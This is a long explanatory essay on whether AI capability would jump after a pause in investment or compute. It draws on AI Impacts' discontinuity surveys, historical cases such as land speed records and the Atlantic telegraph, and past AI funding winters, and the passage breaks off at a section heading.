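# Jumps in AI capability after slowdowns in investment or compute: the historical and empirical evidence

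## What an overhang is and how a jump is measured

In writing about artificial intelligence, an overhang is the gap between the capability AI developers have and what they could quickly reach with resources already available. The term appears mostly in debates about whether to slow AI down. If governments halted the training of new models for some years while chip makers kept improving their chips, developers would resume with better hardware than anyone had ever trained a model on. They might then make years of progress within months, or they might continue at the old pace from where they stopped. Nobody has halted AI development worldwide and then restarted it, so the evidence has to come from other technologies, earlier cuts in AI funding, records of AI performance, experiments and economic models.

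People have used the possibility of a burst to argue against pausing, and even to argue for hurrying. The argument for hurrying is that if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's chips, no single breakthrough can put a backlog of hardware to use all at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this reason for speed in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware. People disagree about whether a burst would be dangerous and also about whether it would happen at all. Evidence can at least partly answer the second question.

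### Two ways a pause can end

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a simple hypothetical case. A policy bans all progress in AI capabilities everywhere for five years, then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban. On the first day after it ends, a developer can use much more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) than anyone could five years earlier.

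AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified versions of what happens after a pause in AI development. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* permanently sets capability back by *t*. In the other, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and developers climb back to it once they are allowed to. As a made-up example, say capability is at 100 and gaining 10 points a year when a five-year pause begins. Without the pause, it would reach 160 after six years. With the pause and no catch-up, it would reach 110 after six years and remain five years behind. With full catch-up, it would still reach about 160, but nearly all of the growth would happen in the sixth year. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two versions but doesn't know where.

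In a thought experiment from the same essay, someone in 2018 somehow runs a training job the size of GPT-4's. The answer depends on how much worse than GPT-4 the resulting model would have been. If only a little worse, most of the gain came from compute, and a developer with new chips can catch up fast. If a lot worse, most of the gain came from things people learned between 2018 and 2023, which a developer can't get just by adding chips.

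The underlying curve also depends partly on what developers do. A team would do better on a 10²⁸ FLOP training run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Models also bring in revenue to pay for larger models, attract investors and researchers, and help with research. A pause interrupts all of this, which is why AI Impacts thinks full catch-up is less realistic than the simple picture suggests.

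The cause of a pause also matters for historical comparisons. A war or a law can stop a technology while its inputs keep improving. Progress may also stall because the problem got harder, and resume only with a new design. The two cases can look identical on a chart, but only the first is a precedent for a pause imposed by policy.

### Spare compute and missing algorithms

*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, says the term has no agreed definition. Its writer asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer prefers a narrower definition, in which a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. These are very different claims, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

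In the narrow sense, an overhang is compute that someone could use immediately. The methods are known, the chips exist or are for sale, and only a rule or a budget prevents their use. AI Impacts suggests measuring this overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the largest permitted run is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could promptly do 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

The broad sense, which is the older one, covers compute that would be enough if somebody knew better algorithms. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defined the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. Anders Sandberg had described how this could happen in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level system will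 use about all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the constraint, chips keep improving after they are already good enough, and whoever finds the missing algorithms can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones.

Nobody can release this second kind of overhang by lifting a ban or signing a cheque. Someone has to find the algorithm first, and Sandberg's reasons for thinking that slow are still good ones. Insights are rare. Experiments take time, and researchers often can't plan the next one until they have the results of the last. He guessed that 10,000 people working for one year could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. He also pointed out that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970, with twenty times as many people in computer science, had brought no comparable growth in machine intelligence. (That was 2010. The second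 observation has aged worse than the first.)

A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* goes further and doubts that the broad sense has any use. The commenter argues that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train a human-level AI, so "enough hardware exists" is true almost regardless of the facts. Another commenter defends a version of the broad sense, arguing that we might be one or two easy discoveries away from needing far less compute, and that this would be worth knowing. That is reasonable, but counting chips can't show how close those discoveries are. From here on, "compute overhang" means chips or budgets that developers have not yet used for training, which is the narrow sense.

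Even when enough compute exists for a vastly larger training run, a developer still has to obtain it. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a huge reserve of potential in the years before ChatGPT, when factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could shift their output to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. By May 2026, on Newman's account, demand had outrun supply so far that rental prices for four-year-old chips were rising. Few chips sit idle in such a market, so a developer who wanted a run that size would have to take chips away from paying customers or buy them from somebody else. There are chips to buy, since the leading developers hold a minority of the world's stock, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research organisation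 Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale also adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product.

### What a pause stops

"Pause", like "overhang", is used loosely. A pause might stop large training runs, chip production, spending, research, or several of these, and the size of the overhang depends on which. The classic way to build up an overhang is to cap training runs while chip production and research continue. A pause that closes chip factories builds up much less. A policy that makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of ideas may build up none, because it leaves no unused stock.

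Inputs also depend on each other. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, another LessWrong essay, argues that a pause would reduce demand for hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software for running large jobs and a concentration of skilled people in one place. Investment in chip research would then fall, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the remaining steps have to happen in order, so working through them after the pause might take nearly as long as it would have without one. AI Impacts likewise cautions against assuming that chip progress would continue undisturbed, because AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips.

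Commenters under the LessWrong essay objected that it describes an unlikely kind of pause. They argued that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs. Companies would still need chips to deploy their existing models, and researchers would keep making those models cheaper to run. Market conditions since then support them on this point. Newman attributes the 2026 shortage to AI agents, systems that work on a task for minutes or hours at a time. A cap on training would not remove this demand, because it comes from running models. The objection is much weaker against a pause that also covers research and deployment, or one that lasts long enough for investors to leave.

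### Effective compute

Chips and methods both improve, and it helps to have one quantity that combines them. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same performance be reached with less compute. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency relative to a base year:

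- Year 0: 10²⁵ FLOP × efficiency 1 = 10²⁵ effective FLOP
- Year 3: 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP × efficiency 27 = about 10²⁷ effective FLOP

In this example, the developer's later run uses only four times as many operations as the first, but efficiency tripled in each of the three years between them, so the later run has about 108 times as much effective compute.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three annual growth factors: about 1.5 for compute per dollar, about 2.5 for spending on hardware, and about 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound. They also cite other work that estimates efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would double the total.

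Suppose large training runs stop for three years, and then a developer trains one new model. The table shows the growth in effective compute over the last model before the halt, depending on what kept improving in the meantime. The right-hand column uses rates from a commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, who argued that the overhang would be enormous.

| What kept growing during the halt | At the rates of Genewein and colleagues | At the commenter's rates |
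|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.4 times | 64 times |
| Chips and algorithms | 91 times | 4,096 times |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 1,424 times | about 32,800 times |

The commenter's figures look too high, mainly because they are based on a new generation of graphics card every year, each four times better than the last. Over the long run, performance per dollar has improved 1.5 times a year, so the chip assumption alone accounts for a nineteenfold difference.

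With no halt, three years would have brought the full factor of 1,424. In the left-hand column, the developer recovers about a sixth of that, counting in orders of magnitude, if only chips improve, and a little over three-fifths if research also continues. We therefore can't say whether there would be an overhang after three years without specifying what researchers did during the halt.

This calculation uses growth rates from years without a pause. During a pause, researchers who can't do large training runs may find fewer improvements, especially if some methods help more as training compute grows. Effective compute is also an input, so a hundredfold rise in it does not mean a model is a hundred times as capable by any measure users would care about.

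### Counting a jump in years

To say that a technology jumped, one needs to know how much progress was normal. AI Impacts has a simple procedure, which it explains in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Take the last value before the advance, work out the past rate of progress, and ask how many years at that rate the advance would have taken. Then subtract the years that really passed:

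years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measure rises by 2 units a year to 600, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than ten years and counts those of a hundred or more as large. For exponential trends, it measures progress as proportional growth. It separately judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful, and calls the jumps that pass "robust".

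The 95 is less precise than it looks, because the past rate depends partly on which trend the analyst chooses. Suppose progress in the last decade before the advance had been 20 units a year. An analyst who started the trend there would count 10 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 5 years, which AI Impacts would not record. Results for real cases vary as widely. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applies the method to 38 trends. It finds that the steamship *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if they were on a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Land speed records contain no discontinuity above ten years when measured against one straight line, but four when the analyst divides the history into several lines.

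The choice between reasonable metrics can matter even more. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives when measured by energy released per unit of weight. They may not have been an advance at all in cost-effectiveness, though AI Impacts calls its evidence on that weak.

The method also fails to count full catch-up after a pause as a discontinuity, although this is what people who worry about overhangs have in mind. It subtracts the elapsed years, so a technology that makes no progress for a century and then a century's progress in a day scores zero, as AI Impacts points out. A list of discontinuities can therefore be empty even if every pause in history ended in a jump back to the old trend.

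Even this result depends on how the data were recorded. The discontinuity is zero when the series lists only new records, because the last entry then dates from before the pause. If the series has a reading for every year, the last entry is the previous year's unchanged value, and the same leap is a discontinuity of 99 years if the analyst keeps the old growth rate. Looking for catch-up directly requires comparing growth after the pause with growth before it, and checking how many years behind the old trend the technology remains.

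## Surveys of other technologies, with and without a pause

AI Impacts has done two searches of the history of other technologies. The larger one counts sudden advances of any kind, whether or not they followed a pause, and gives a rough rate for jumps in general. The smaller one looks for technologies that stopped, started again and then caught up with their old trend, so it bears directly on what happens after a pause.

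### How often technologies jump

For the larger survey, AI Impacts started from inventions that someone suspected had caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Its researchers thought of some candidates, searched online for others and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate they chose one or more metrics, preferring those with good historical data, and compared every data point with the trend before it. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, book production, flight speed and deaths from syphilis.

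Twenty of the 38 trends contained a discontinuity of more than ten years of progress, and 15 contained one of at least a century. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can affect several metrics. Many of these jumps mean little, because the earlier trend was too short or too noisy to extrapolate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor.

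On average, large, clear jumps like these made up 14% of a trend's total progress. That average includes 26 trends with no such jumps. In the other 12, jumps made up 38% of the progress, and the rest came in smaller steps.

Discontinuities were much more common in metrics that describe a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Grace found an average of 4.6 in each of the 16 metrics of this kind, and 0.7 in each of the other 22. A single determined person can produce a jump in size. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because he thought it would be good, and it ran at a loss for years. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference may arise because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. If so, AI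 capability should improve fairly smoothly. The survey's two AI series, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuity above ten years.

### Explosives, telegraphs and superconductors

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times TNT. The earlier gain was a factor of four in a millennium. The new one was a factor of 2,250, or about 5.6 successive fourfold gains, so at the old rate it would have taken some 5,600 years. (AI Impacts' own calculation gives the 7,000 years mentioned earlier.)

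Nobody had been holding back the development of nuclear weapons. A few years before the first bomb, even physicists mostly thought one was impossible, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it realised it could. Fission had only recently been discovered, and because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, it was hard to start with weak bombs and improve them gradually. The Manhattan Project then spent around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This history is useful evidence of what a scientific discovery can lead to when a government funds it, but it offers little evidence about the effects of a pause.

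The telegraph case comes closer because it includes a gap in funding. Before 1858, a message between New York and London went by ship and took over a week. The first working cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. AI Impacts counts this as 2,085 years of progress for a message of 140 characters, though a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before the next one worked. Grace attributes most of that delay to lack of support, and the final year to a cable that broke and sank after the crew had laid over a thousand miles of it. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind all five attempts, kept raising money and forming new companies. The second working cable, in 1866, produced another discontinuity, of 1,335 years.

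In this case, the technology lost funding and then made a large jump after the money returned. But the backers had lost enthusiasm because the early cables failed, so the technology itself caused much of the interruption. The jump also went far beyond what the 1858 cable had achieved. On a graph of message speeds, the first cable's gain is barely visible next to the second's.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, improved slowly for decades and then jumped. The first, discovered in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin. The record temperature then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and a year later a related one worked above 90. That gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years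 at the old rate, close to the 140-year discontinuity that AI Impacts records. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

Catch-up growth from an overhang brings a technology back to its old trend and then ends, but the superconductor jump started a faster trend. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She says someone should check the count before relying on it. If it holds, a typical jump in the survey came from a new method with a lot of room for improvement, and had little to do with progress stored up during a pause.

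### Why the rate is an upper bound

AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so its survey would find a much higher rate of jumps than a survey of all technologies. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the rate in similar trends. The bound is loose because some series cover a short period and may have had jumps outside it.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias of AI Impacts' hand-picked sample. He read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity and 13 might have had one, and he called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of the big ones would prove large and robust on closer inspection, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. In AI Impacts'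 sample, 32% of trends had a jump of that kind.

Sempere's method depends heavily on his own judgement, but AI Impacts' earlier investigations of eight of his 50 technologies provide a partial check. He had marked seven of the eight as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts' measurements confirmed three. Eight cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that a quick reading of history finds more jumps than careful measurement does, and that his discount of two-thirds was about right.

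So large, clear jumps do happen, in perhaps one technology in ten. These surveys leave open what happens after an interruption.

### A search for catch-up growth

In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched directly for overhang in other technologies and concluded that they do not show it.

He went through the 21 case studies and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them recording a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. These gave him several hundred graphs, which he searched for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Whenever he found this pattern, he tried to work out why progress had stopped and why it had then sped up. To count as an overhang, the pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, because only then is it a precedent for a pause imposed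 by policy. Better inputs also had to drive the later growth. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised.

A common statistical model of technology costs gives a reason to expect an answer like Heninger's. The model is a random walk with drift, in which costs fall by some average percentage each year, plus or minus random variation, and each year starts from where the last one ended. Researchers have used models of this kind to forecast the costs of 53 technologies. After a year without progress, these models do not predict a catch-up, because nothing in them pulls costs back to the earlier trend. An overhang would be an exception, since it requires some other input to keep improving while the technology stands still.

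The biggest weakness of Heninger's search is that he doesn't report how many of his several hundred graphs contained a pause with an outside cause. He found only one such pause followed by faster growth. That would be strong evidence against overhangs if there were fifty such pauses, but very weak evidence if there were three. He says that many series have pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he doesn't separate those pauses by cause.

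### Land speed records

Drivers raised the land speed record from 134 mph in 1922 to about 369 mph in August 1939. The Second World War then diverted industry to higher priorities. John Cobb reached 394 mph in 1947, and nobody broke his record for 16 years.

Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. The first record cars to use jet engines had second-hand military ones. According to GE Aerospace's *Life in the fast lane* (2016), the engine in a car that Nathan Ostrich brought to the Bonneville salt flats in 1962 came from a design for the F-86 Sabre fighter. In 1963 Craig Breedlove took the record at 407 mph. He held it for about a year, Michigan Public (2024) reports, until the half-brothers Walt and Art Arfons built rival jet cars and raised it to 413 and then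 434 mph. By November 1965 Breedlove had reached 601 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* gives the rate of progress as 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car and 164 mph a year just after it.

A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 rises by 13.6 mph a year. The table extends that line and shows how many years behind it the actual record was, as a measure of how much lost ground the jet cars recovered.

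| Date | Record (mph) | Old trend (mph) | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1947 | 394 | 479 | 6 |
| August 1963, before the first jet record | 394 | 695 | 22 |
| November 1965 | 601 | 726 | 9 |
| October 1983 | 633 | 969 | 25 |
| October 1997 | 763 | 1,160 | 29 |

In a little over two years, the jet cars made up 13 of the 22 lost years. Progress then stalled again, and by 1983 the record was further behind the old trend than it had been before the jets. This is substantial catch-up growth, but the record never regained its old trend. (It might not have followed that trend without a war either. The line would have had cars breaking the sound barrier in the late 1960s.)

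The case is more complicated than Heninger's summary suggests. Most of the gap came after the war, so the war explains only part of it. The rules also discouraged jet cars, because motor racing's governing body required the engine to drive the wheels. It at first refused to recognise Breedlove's 1963 record, partly because his engine didn't. A better engine was also not enough by itself. In July 1964 Donald Campbell reached 403 mph in a car with a powerful gas turbine driving its wheels, only 9 mph faster than Cobb had gone 17 years earlier. The big gains came from cars pushed directly by the engine's thrust, which was a change of design as well as of input.

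Land speed records also involved very little money. The most expensive record cars have cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and Freethink's *Why has no one broken the land speed record for 25 years?* attributes the absence of new records since 1997 to a lack of money. Heninger argues that if land speed had mattered more, someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner and progress would have been smoother. That seems right for a technology that people are free to develop. It is less reassuring about a legal ban, because the people who would gain most from using a better input are not allowed to use it.

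The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is another possible example, which Heninger doesn't discuss. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the crossing but suspended it during the First World War. After the war, several teams prepared to compete, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown won in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The pause had an outside cause, the main input improved in the meantime, and a large jump followed. But aeroplanes had no earlier record of crossings to catch up with. Grace also explains most of the jump without the pause. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop. The war may have made the jump larger by delaying the first attempt, but we can't tell by how much.

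### Pauses with causes inside the technology

The graph that best matches the feared pattern is for optical fibre, the glass cable that carries most long-distance data. Bandwidth multiplied by distance follows a clear trend, pauses, then grows rapidly back to the trend, which continues for at least another decade. Fibre improved in generations, each with its own S-curve, in which progress was slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the design reached its limits. Most new generations needed one significant change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Heninger therefore rejects fibre as an example of the pattern.

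Particle accelerators look similar, with three S-curves between about 1930 and 2010. Physicists got diminishing returns from each design and then switched to a better one. Despite the stalls and recoveries, the larger survey found no jump in either technology equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

Heninger is right to exclude both. The fibre case shows that progress can return to an old trend after a delay, but engineers recovered the lost time by working throughout the delay on the problems that had held them up, and solving them. A ban on research would have stopped that work.

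### Prohibition and nuclear power

The United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920 and legalised them in 1933. Industrial methods improved a lot in those years, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol. If bans create overhangs, American drinks should have become much cheaper to make almost as soon as Prohibition ended.

Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data for the years before and after Prohibition, because the government changed how it reported prices. He used consumption instead, which was lower after Prohibition than before. This is weak evidence about the cost of running a brewery, because people may have drunk less for other reasons. They may have lost the habit, and in 1933 many were out of work.

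His other regulatory example is the cost of building nuclear power stations in the United States, which fell quickly in the 1960s and then rose steeply as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power say that reasonable rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. The overhang model assumes that the old trend continued underneath, so it implies that lifting the rules should make reactors about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects.

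The figure of a million is weak because it extrapolates a trend from only 1963 to 1966, and Heninger himself doubts that the trend would have lasted. The example also shows only what people expect to happen, since nobody has removed the rules. A commenter on the essay argued that there is an overhang of designs, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built, but that the workers, mines and factories that would have grown up alongside those reactors don't exist. If the rules were relaxed, the commenter would therefore expect growth to be slow at first and then faster, but never to bring the industry fully back to where it would have been. This forecast is also untested, but it describes a partial catch-up, which a choice between "overhang" and "no overhang" leaves out.

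### Why there might be so few examples

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. His first is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposed it has become poorer. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. After a conference at Asilomar the following year, strict guidelines replaced the halt. Some of the guidelines have since loosened, but they are still tighter than the rules before 1974.

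This helps explain why history has few clean tests, but it is no reason to expect slow progress after a ban ends. Heninger also cites a preprint in which Zach Freitas-Groff found that about 40% of policies narrowly decided in state referendums were still in force a century later. Most of the others had ended within a few decades, so it wouldn't be unusual for a ban to end. The explanation also doesn't apply to a pause caused by a war, a chip shortage or a loss of funding.

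Next, he argues that a ban destroys hype. New technologies often make no profit and depend on promises, so once investors see that a government may shut a field down, they put their money elsewhere. Students choose other careers and experienced people leave. Money can return quickly after a ban, but people take longer, which is a good reason to expect a slow restart after a pause of several years. A slow restart doesn't rule out a jump, though. Investors stayed away from the Atlantic telegraph for most of eight years, and the next working cable still produced an enormous jump. The argument is also weaker for a technology that already earns money from customers who want to keep using it.

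The third explanation, the fall in demand for the input, fits the evidence best. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers carried on regardless of what happened to the record attempts. The only technology in the search that clearly rebounded after an outside interruption was one whose main input didn't depend on it. A single case can't establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if Heninger were right about demand.

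### Objections to the answer "No"

Some readers of the essay thought its examples supported the opposite conclusion. Heninger replied that the examples only resemble overhang, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that look nothing like it. Another reader would have preferred a summary like "none matched and one barely did", which is more accurate because land speed meets all of Heninger's conditions except a full return to the trend. If AI developers made up 13 of 22 lost years of progress in two years, most people who worry about overhangs would be alarmed.

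The best new candidate in the comments was naval construction between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 practically stopped the building of new battleships, and it lapsed in 1936. Meanwhile, aircraft and their engines improved greatly. One commenter counted each escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one and calculated that the American carrier force grew from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers to 61.2 during the Second World War, more than eightfold.

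Heninger looked at data on total tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the other great powers. After talking to a naval historian, he decided that the data were too poor to use, because they mixed warships with support vessels and some values seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He also objected that the size of a navy mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on it. This objection is stronger. The United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan with or without a treaty, so counting ships can't separate stored-up progress from wartime spending. A fair test would compare what ships of a given cost could do before and after the treaty, but nobody in the discussion had figures for that.

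A more general objection is that AI may differ from most of the technologies in the search. A reader of AI Impacts' blog argued that most technologies don't develop an overhang because their progress is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI progress may instead depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause work on their most advanced models. In that case, AI would resemble the record cars more than the technologies in the hundreds of graphs without catch-up growth.

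How closely jet-powered racing cars resemble AI depends on how much of the demand for chips would survive a pause, and AI developers are far larger customers for chips than racing drivers ever were for jet engines. Heninger accepts that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible and worth worrying about, but he thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. His search gives some support to that view for technologies in general. However, it contains no clear case in which a government stopped a valuable technology, the technology's main input kept improving, and the government then fully lifted the restrictions.

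## Past cuts in AI funding and what followed them

AI research has been through several funding slumps, known as AI winters. Sponsors withdrew, sometimes for a decade or more, while computers kept getting faster and cheaper. If unused hardware builds up into an overhang, research should have advanced unusually fast once funding returned. The winters resemble an AI pause more closely than racing cars do, but they are seriously flawed tests. Sponsors usually withdrew because the results had disappointed them, so the technology itself partly caused the pauses.

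### Machine translation after 1966

In 1964 three US government agencies set up a committee, ALPAC, to judge whether computers could usefully translate Russian documents. John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired it, and its report came out in 1966. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee found that documents translated with the Air Force's program took 109 days to arrive, mainly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication. Outside contractors took at least 65 days. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. It saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended spending on aids for human translators instead.

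The committee put past spending at about $20 million over ten years. That was more than the government paid for translation in a single year, according to the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the committee's figure included computer equipment, conferences and research that had little to do with translation.

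Funding began to fall before the report. Air Force spending fell by two-thirds, from $2.045 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, according to the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*. Spending had fluctuated before, falling from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. The project at Georgetown University, whose output the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The official figures stop in 1965, so they don't show the full size of the cut. Hutchins describes about ten years of general neglect in the United States, and about twenty without substantial government funding.

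R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, remained optimistic and told *Science* that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years (Nelson, 1967). It didn't, but in 1970, only four years into the funding drought, the Air Force replaced its old program with a clearly better one called Systran. Peter Toma had built a forerunner of Systran at his own company after leaving Georgetown in 1962.

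Comparing quality before and after the cut is difficult because few early translations survive together with the original text. Hutchins (2003), in *Has machine translation improved?*, found some that did and ran the originals through 2003 programs. A Russian passage that the Air Force's program had made almost unreadable in 1959 was translated much better, though still not well. A passage that Systran had translated in 1976 was only marginally better. The old version has a helicopter making a "vertical fitting" where the Russian means a landing, and the new version has "fitting/landing". Translation from French improved more. In Systran's 1983 translation, employers worried that "she" would suppress jobs, where "she" referred to a cut in working hours. By 2003, Systran translated the pronoun correctly.

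Hutchins calls the comparison informal. He had only a few texts and could test only the programs available to ordinary users, not the expensive versions sold to companies. Still, if a large overhang had built up while funding was low, it should have been visible by 2003. Research had revived in the 1980s with new approaches, according to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*, but Systran's Russian translations had hardly changed.

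Machine translation eventually improved sharply with statistical systems, which learn from large collections of existing translations instead of following rules written by people, as older programs did. According to teaching notes from the University of Arizona, IBM's statistical system, Candide, did surprisingly well in US government tests in the mid-1990s but did not surpass Systran. In a 2003 test, similar systems beat every commercial program that took part. The blog post *Progress in Machine Translation* describes 2002 to 2003 as a particularly dramatic year, when researchers moved from translating single words to translating phrases, though it offers only anecdotal evidence. By then, 37 years had passed since ALPAC. The US defence research agency DARPA was paying for much of the work, and researchers had far better computers, far more digital text and a new method. Any of these might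 explain the gain.

### Speech recognition after 1969

Three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce argued in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that general-purpose speech recognition was far off, because listeners use what they already know to fill in much of what they hear. A native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. Furui (2015) reports in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research, and that Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it several years later.

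Work did stop and restart, but only at Bell Labs. Government money supported important work elsewhere, as EBSCO's *Speech Recognition Machines Master One Thousand Words* notes, so Bell Labs could use other people's results when it resumed. The surviving measurements are also too few and too far apart to show whether progress sped up after the halt. In 1952, a Bell Labs machine could recognise the spoken numbers from one to ten. By 1988, the laboratory had systems for connected speech with vocabularies of up to several hundred words, according to *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988).

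*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes Sphinx II, a speech recognition program that a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992. It could handle a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker. The program ran on a workstation with special signal-processing circuits and learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Faster hardware, new data and a statistical method had again arrived together. The group's leader, Raj Reddy, had been working on speech since the 1960s, so the advance didn't follow a pause.

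### Britain after 1973, and the Lisp machines

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI research in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British work in the field lost support. Large sums returned ten years later, when the government started the Alvey programme for advanced computing in response to Japanese competition. American researchers had kept working throughout, so British groups could take up their methods in 1983 without having developed them. A quick British recovery would therefore mostly show how fast research spreads between countries, rather than whether capability jumps after a funding gap. The same would be true of a recovery after any AI pause that only one country joined.

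The slump of the late 1980s was commercial. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Around 1987 the market for these machines collapsed, partly because ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less.

Moravec saw the same thing happen repeatedly in robotics. Researchers would build a special-purpose computer for vision and take about five years to make it usable, by which time they could buy the same power more cheaply in a general-purpose one. In terms of overhang, then, the winter of the late 1980s was a strange one, because AI companies lost their investors just as researchers were about to get much better computers.

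### Thirty years at one MIPS

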